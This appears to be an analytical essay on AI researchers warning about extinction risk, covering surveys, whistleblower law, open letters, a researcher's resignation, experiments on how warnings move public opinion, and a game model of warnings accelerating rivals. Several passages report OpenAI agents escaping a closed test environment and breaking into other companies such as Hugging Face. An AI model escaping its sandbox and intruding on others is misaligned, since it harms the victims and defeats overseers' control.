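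Other studies varied the probability and held the expected harm roughly constant. In one, 539 Americans considered a storm that was either very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, or almost certain (99%) but would kill only one million. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. A Chinese sample of 381 was more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. When 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue, they also preferred anonymity more strongly for the unlikely threat, though only by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale.

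In the most relevant study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning society and the government, over the next five years, about two risks from advanced AI. One was unlikely but severe, the other likely but only moderately severe, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers' average worry about criticism was 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one. This shows that AI researchers expect the same penalty as everyone else. The study measured fear of criticism, not willingness to speak, so it doesn't show how many of them would keep quiet as a result.

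People who expect blame for a false alarm seem to be right. Judges and lawyers, whose job requires them to assess conduct fairly, showed outcome bias by rating a decision to warn as less justified when the harm did not occur than when it did.

Caviola and colleagues also looked for conditions that make warning easier. Participants were much more willing to speak about an unlikely risk if somebody else had already done so, since they would share the blame. In a simulation where experts disagreed about how likely the harm was, this produced a cascade in which the most worried or least cautious spoke first and each warning made the next one easier. A group of equally worried people could remain silent much longer, because none of them would have enough reason to start. Objective evidence of the danger also made warning easier.

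Speakers can also reduce the penalty on their own. When a harm did not happen, people had more trust in the person who had warned of it, and blamed them less, if the warning had said how likely the harm was. So a researcher who believes there is a 5% chance of disaster gains some protection by saying "5%". "AI could kill everyone" is an equally accurate statement of that belief, but listeners may hear it as a prediction.

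All these scenarios were imaginary, and no participant stood to lose a job or a reputation. In the first study, even participants who could only warn publicly leaned slightly towards doing so. Real researchers also have fears that the experiments leave out, such as losing influence inside their company, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described in 2025. The studies are good evidence that reputational pressure exists and grows as the risk becomes less likely, but poor evidence of how strong it is compared with loyalty, money or simple disagreement.

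### Contracts and whistleblower law

A company can also use financial pressure to keep researchers silent. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

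In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to abandon agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but no law yet governed many of the dangers that worried them.

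California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

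California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming probably has to rely on older state law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for speaking to a journalist or posting on social media.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is broader than the Californian law because it covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and employers cannot remove its protection by contract. It also protects public statements, but normally only if the whistleblower has already gone to the authorities without result, or has good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that reporting to them would bring retaliation. However, the information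 must concern a breach of the law, and the AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. The directive may also be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

These laws suit an employee like Roger Boisjoly, who knew of a specific fault in a machine. They do little for a researcher who believes the whole industry is moving too fast, because that belief isn't a report of wrongdoing and the researcher would naturally take it to the public. The researcher may be free to speak, but an employer who objects has considerable freedom to punish them for it.

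Nolan noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public, will have to disclose their risks to investors. Anthropic plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026).

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

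On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning of a real risk that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They explained that fear of competitors keeps any company or country from slowing down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems.

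An open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one early count that found 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include many people who do no research.

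When researchers sign a joint letter, nobody has to be the first to speak out. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Buteau and Bagiński had wanted public statements for the same reason a year earlier. Nanda, who also signed, had said in 2025 that he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees joined a public call for a ban on building AGI. More than 1,000 had now signed a warning.

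However, they had signed something much milder than a ban. The letter asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, but left open whether anyone should slow down. It didn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz considered this a strength, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Nate Soares, who had urged plainer speech the year before, thought the letter still understated the danger. He objected in particular to the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that readers would take it to mean the recent break-ins, while some signatories meant the replacement of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate. Because of it, the number of signatures shows how many employees want the means to slow down, but is very weak evidence of how many expect a catastrophe.

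The employers' support also made signing easier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with the company's leadership. The letter is good evidence that permission from senior people matters, but weak evidence that staff will speak against their employer's wishes.

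The shared statement was cautious, but signing it alongside more than a thousand colleagues gave some researchers a place to go further in comments under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

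Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, had signed the July letter, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

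Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the passage, in which he also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He asked researchers still at the companies to consider whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions.

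In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake. So in resigning he was making a forecast and reporting what colleagues believe. Whistleblower law offers little protection to someone like him, who worked on pretraining, addressed the public and alleged no breach.

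Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he was leaving the industry, which removed much of the career risk that keeps other people quiet.

Several of Coxon's colleagues confirmed within a day what he had written about them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

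Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but called the pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. *The AI Apocalypse?* asked why they had all taken so long to speak up.

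These replies support Coxon's main point that some senior people privately hold the fears he described. They are weaker evidence of how many do, because people who disagreed had little reason to reply to a popular post by a colleague who had just resigned, and only a small fraction of the companies' thousands of employees wrote anything. Hubinger's "within the next decade" is also longer than Coxon's "by the end of the decade". Marks's remark about seniority, if true, would help reconcile the replies with the UCL survey, whose industry respondents came from a much wider group than the leaders of frontier developers.

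The replies look like the cascade in the simulation, with each statement making the next one safer. But Coxon was far from the first to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about risk. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, whereas Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

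Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown since the winter, and part to an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A post can spread this way whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma. The cascade also doesn't fully explain the behaviour of his colleagues, who had presumably formed their views before they saw his post. More people were speaking than in February, but the Hugging Face break-in had also supplied the kind of objective evidence that makes warning easier, and the July letter had shown that their employers would tolerate some public alarm. All this happened within two months, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

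More current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke later that month, in video statements recorded by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In one, Nanda called his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". Several participants told Palisade that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, The Jerusalem Post reported. Employees may feel that pressure every day even if no one tells them to keep quiet.

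Neither company had responded when the Associated Press published Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, or when NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) appeared three days later. Amodei then responded with his essay calling for the industry to slow down. On 13 September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* carried his statement that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), he told CNN the same day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

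Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, and that a private company should not decide when the final stage begins. As paddo pointed out, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who took part in the Palisade project, thought the companies' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot". In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

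## What warnings do to public opinion

Jacob Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but that does not show that anyone believed the warning or acted on it. Researchers can measure a warning's effect by randomly assigning people to read either the warning or something else, then comparing their answers. One set of experiments tested the complaint, made by *Nature*'s editors among others, that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI already causes.

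### Concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. A control group saw no headlines, and the other participants read five news headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered its present harms, and a third's covered its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

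Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

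On a 5-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated present harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did, whereas we would expect lower ratings if such warnings distracted people from those harms. The rise in the third experiment was 0.12 points, which could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

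Only one result suggested that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Even if the drop was real, readers may have rated harms such as job losses lower only in comparison with extinction, while still caring about them as much as before.

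Participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. Someone who took extinction literally could hardly give it the same rating as biased decisions by software, so some participants may have imagined something milder or rated every harm near the top of the scale.

These experiments are good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias or fraud. They can't show what happens over months of news coverage, because participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space, legislatures limited time and foundations limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on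 treating AI systems as if they were people, likewise cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals and leaves open how long-run warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

Anyone making that institutional argument has to show causation as well as correlation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then diverts attention from present harms. Talk of extinction and investment did grow at about the same time, but the paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the new investment made people more worried. It also questions whether more investment necessarily means less attention to present harms.

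Both sides can cite government agendas from late 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, focused on the most advanced models and their possible dangers. Nobody can say what either government would have done without the warnings.

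### An hour of argument at Harvard

A few headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point, and a longer argument might do more. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

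Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the audience's anonymous survey answers from before and after the event. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range.

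The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Still, 29 of the 35 who changed their answer moved up, far more than chance would produce.

People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, although two people are too few to show a pattern. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in both confidence and estimates as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a fluent speaker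 could produce the same result while arguing for something false. The survey therefore measures persuasion, not whether the estimates became more accurate.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a sympathetic room or wanting to please the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce the wish to please but may not remove it. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and he had a book and a cause to promote. His audience had also chosen to come, and the comparison includes only 89 of the 180 or so people who attended. Before the talk, 93% of those 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Because the second survey came straight after the event,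 it can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

A pilot study by Wilson suggests that much less than an hour may be enough to change opinions. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson's participants judged their own change, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the questioner hopes for. Kestin and Soares used a better method, asking the same question twice. Hoes and Gilardi used a still better one, comparing random groups, and found the smallest effects of these studies.

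### Whether concern leads to action

Governments respond to people who write letters, sign petitions and vote, so a warning that only makes people more worried may change little. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction worry people without moving them to act. The team comes from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They want strong rules on AI and take the danger of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children instead.

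Their explanation is psychological. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death by dismissing or avoiding them. They also underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI improving itself ever faster feel unreal to them. They find it hard to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives, whereas a parent can easily imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

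The 1983 television film *The Day After* is hard for this theory to explain, because it frightened viewers with mass death in a nuclear war and still affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people can point to something that has already happened.

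They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 they ranked only fourth of the six themes.

This method is good for ranking messages, but it can't show that a message fails to move people. When respondents must choose a worst message from every set, some theme has to come last, even if all six would get people to act. The respondents also didn't sign or send anything, and stated preferences can mislead. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Ganga Shreedhar explains that people said they would prefer gentle, polite messages about the climate, but when her team tested different messages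 on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told readers what to do worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues have a similar problem with their own winning theme. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Campaigners had directed most of their effort at elite institutions rather than the public, so the lack of a mass movement by 2025 does not prove that their message had failed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously, and making social media videos for the public was a change of strategy.

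A March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults provides stronger evidence for the same conclusion. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the research group Social Change Lab planned to show different AI harms to different groups and then offer them a real action, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post summarising the trial, reports that on an index of willingness to act, environmental harm from AI scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a petition for AI regulation.

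Random assignment makes this a fairer test than asking people to rank messages. But the index measures willingness to act, and the petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so the results don't show that a warning about water use produces seven times as much action as one about extinction. Jobs did best in the American ranking but only moderately well in Britain, which suggests that the harm that worries people most may not be the one that most moves them to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, and people get angry more easily with a company that raises their electricity bill than about something that hasn't happened and that AI developers say they also fear.

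The same post contrasts a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people attended the protest, while the petition got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing takes less effort than marching, and the petitioners were trying to stop one building near their homes.

In the summer of 2026, people warning about extinction from AI gained the kind of example they had lacked. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans reacted to a script about AI. In July, participants were told that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, more was known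 about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the argument about the three executives with that story. Most participants had not heard it before, and many were horrified. Catastrophe no longer seemed to them like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

The result is what we would expect from Trippenbach and colleagues' reply about *The Day After*, but Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. In the August version, for example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped.

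Engagious also found in July that participants, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, supported all six policies it described, including compulsory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggested in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement, which has made a distant danger tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

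If Soares is right that talking only about milder dangers misleads listeners, a researcher who privately expects a catastrophe has less freedom to choose which dangers to discuss. The researcher can avoid most of that objection by opening with a present harm and then going on to the larger fear, as Engagious's script did, but not by stopping after the present harm.

### Fear, false alarms and fatigue

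Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease or accidents. One of their main theories, the extended parallel process model, holds that people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and personal, and then whether they can do anything effective about it. People who answer yes to both try to reduce the danger. People who see a serious threat but no useful response try to reduce their fear instead, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

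The evidence mostly supports the theory. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 papers and found that messages based on fear generally work. They work better when they also tell people how to respond. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear combined with an effective response changed behaviour most, while strong fear without one produced the most defensive reactions. The newer analysis found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, so the danger of scaring people into denial may be smaller than Witte and Allen thought.

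These findings also suggest another explanation for Trippenbach and colleagues' results. Warnings about lung cancer remind people of death too, and they can work, partly because a smoker can quit. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone has no equivalent step to take. They can write to a representative or sign a petition, but they have little reason to think either will stop a company on another continent. The lack of anything useful to do may explain the weakness of extinction messages just as well as the fear of death does. A researcher who warns the public could test this by naming a measure and the official who could adopt it.

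Strong feelings about a risk do not necessarily lead people to support policies against it or give money. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories, after an experiment with short fictional accounts of AI risk matched for length and tone. Vividness may well increase concern. However, in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised study of personalised messages about the climate, readers seemed to feel more empathy with future generations but showed no detectable change in their support for climate policy or donations to charity.

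If the harm keeps failing to arrive, people blame the person who warned them and may also stop responding to anyone's warnings. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and lost a large sum if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A decision aid advised them when to salt, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very frequent and also when they were very rare, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

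Trust can fall as well. In a survey that Joseph Ripberger and colleagues published in the same year, Americans who thought tornado warnings were often wrong trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less said they were less likely to respond to a warning.

People find out the next morning whether a weather forecast was right, so they soon learn how reliable the forecaster is. A warning about AI risk over the next decade gives them almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a researcher is right about a 5% danger and that there is no danger. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the researcher's view a probability of 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%. That would fall to 33% if the researcher had put the danger at 50%, and to zero if the researcher had said disaster was certain. Stating a low number therefore protects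 the speaker's credibility, as it did in Caviola and colleagues' experiments.

Over a decade, listeners may remember the frightening part of a warning and forget the number that came with it. The experiments on AI warnings can't show whether this happens, because each exposed people to warnings on a single occasion. To measure whether people tire of warnings, researchers would have to follow the same people through years of headlines.

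### Who gives the warning

Engagious's focus groups suggest that the same warning may work differently depending on who gives it, but a proper test has to keep the words the same and change only the speaker. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an experiment from April 2026. Each of 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. Zhang randomly attributed the post to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

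That last measure would show whether scientists lose some of the public's trust when they issue a warning, which the other experiments on AI warnings don't measure. Zhang's description of the data gives the design but not the results, so it is still unclear whether people believe a scientist's warning about AI more readily than a company's. Even a clear answer from China might not apply in the United States, where Engagious found that conservatives and liberals reacted differently to the same three executives.

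Listeners often hear speakers who disagree. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from AI, and trusted them most when both sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If the same held for long-run AI risk, a worried minority of experts would have influence out of proportion to its size. But sheltering from a storm takes an afternoon, whereas halting AI development would mean giving up a great deal, so people could also expect to regret heeding the warning.

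### Numbers and admitted uncertainty

Researchers may hesitate to give a probability because they think admitting doubt will make them look ignorant. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported the best-known experiments on this, five studies with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without saying how uncertain the figures were. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly. Most of the loss came from uncertainty expressed in words, and a numerical range did little harm.

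Those figures came from measurements and had fairly narrow ranges. A researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgment, and an honest range for the whole field would run from almost 0% to almost 100%. People may not treat such a range as calmly as they treat the margin of error on a migration statistic. Giving the estimate as a number may also suggest a calculation that nobody has made, so a careful speaker would explain where the number comes from.

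Risk estimates can also alarm the public more than they alarm AI researchers. To researchers, a 10% chance of disaster may sound moderate, since it implies that disaster probably won't happen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Axios reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear such estimates "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". That reaction is reasonable if the speaker means the estimate seriously. A number is also more precise than the word "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a million.

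Zhou and colleagues tested how detailed warnings should be on chatbots that people consult about their health. They assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The baseline group saw only the usual line at the bottom of the screen, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards that described particular risks and showed an example of a bad answer. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some participants also read an explanation of how language models produce such errors.

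The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale, and the health cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining what caused the errors had no clear effect. Participants who read the cards also became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people who wanted emotional company from a chatbot still preferred the chatbot.

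Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was 3.85 among those who read them and 3.97 in the baseline group, too small a difference to rule out chance. Only participants who already understood AI well became more confident. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and some of the baseline group's confidence was probably misplaced, since the people who knew least about AI were among the most confident. In their written comments, many participants said they would now check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

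## What warnings give to rivals, misusers and AI models

Rival developers and would-be attackers can read public warnings, and AI companies may train new models on them. A true and well-meant warning could therefore do harm by speeding up a rival, helping an attacker or giving a model a bad example to imitate.

### Why a warning might speed up a rival

A company that reports a dangerous ability in its own system also reveals that it has built a system with that ability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses the consequences as a game between two developers. The first has verified evidence of a hazard and can publish a warning or stay silent. The second, a rival, sees whether there is a warning and then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up its research. Defenders, such as companies that maintain vulnerable software, act on any warning, which makes an accident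 less likely.

Ding assumes that the warning proves the hazard is real but reveals nothing else about the system. The rival still learns something, because advanced projects turn up dangerous abilities more often than less advanced ones do. An advanced developer, in this game, has reached a technical milestone but could still lose its lead. The outcome depends on six quantities:

- q is the probability that the developer is advanced, given that it has found a hazard.
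- u is the belief at which the rival speeds up. The rival accelerates if it thinks the developer is advanced with a probability above u.
- b is the developer's gain from reporting. It includes the lower risk of an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.
- K_L and K_H are the losses that a less advanced and an advanced developer suffer if the rival accelerates. K_H is larger because an advanced developer has a more valuable lead to lose.
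- C is the top of the range of reporting costs, such as the expense of checking results and removing sensitive details. Each developer's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.

A developer warns if the benefit of warning, b, is larger than its reporting cost plus its expected loss from the rival's response. If the rival accelerates after a fraction x of warnings, an advanced developer warns with probability (b − K_H x)/C and a less advanced one with probability (b − K_L x)/C. Advanced developers stay silent more often, even with the same evidence and reporting costs, because they lose more when the rival accelerates (K_H > K_L). The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a hazard found in a compulsory inspection.

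If q is no greater than u, warnings never make the rival accelerate. Suppose instead that q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 6 and b = 2. If the rival accelerated after every warning, an advanced developer would gain 2 and lose 2 before subtracting any reporting cost, so none would warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. But if the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. The rival would then believe there was a 0.6 chance that a warning came from an advanced developer, which is high enough to make it accelerate.

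In the only stable outcome, which lies between these extremes, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. One in six advanced developers and one in four less advanced ones then report their hazards. Because 60% of developers are advanced and 40% are less advanced, a warning is equally likely to come from either kind (0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4 × 1/4). At this probability of 0.5, the rival gains nothing by accelerating more or less often.

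Ding shows that the rival accelerates after a fraction b/b† of warnings, up to a maximum of 1, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u). The threshold b† is the gain from reporting at which acceleration becomes certain. Here it is 2 + 0.2/0.1 = 4, so raising b from 2 to 3 makes the rival accelerate after three quarters of warnings instead of half. (Ding also requires C to exceed b + K_H, which keeps b below 4 in this example.)

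| | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that report a hazard | 16.7% | 25% |
| Less advanced developers that report a hazard | 25% | 37.5% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the developer is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a hazard leads to a warning and then to acceleration | 10% | 22.5% |

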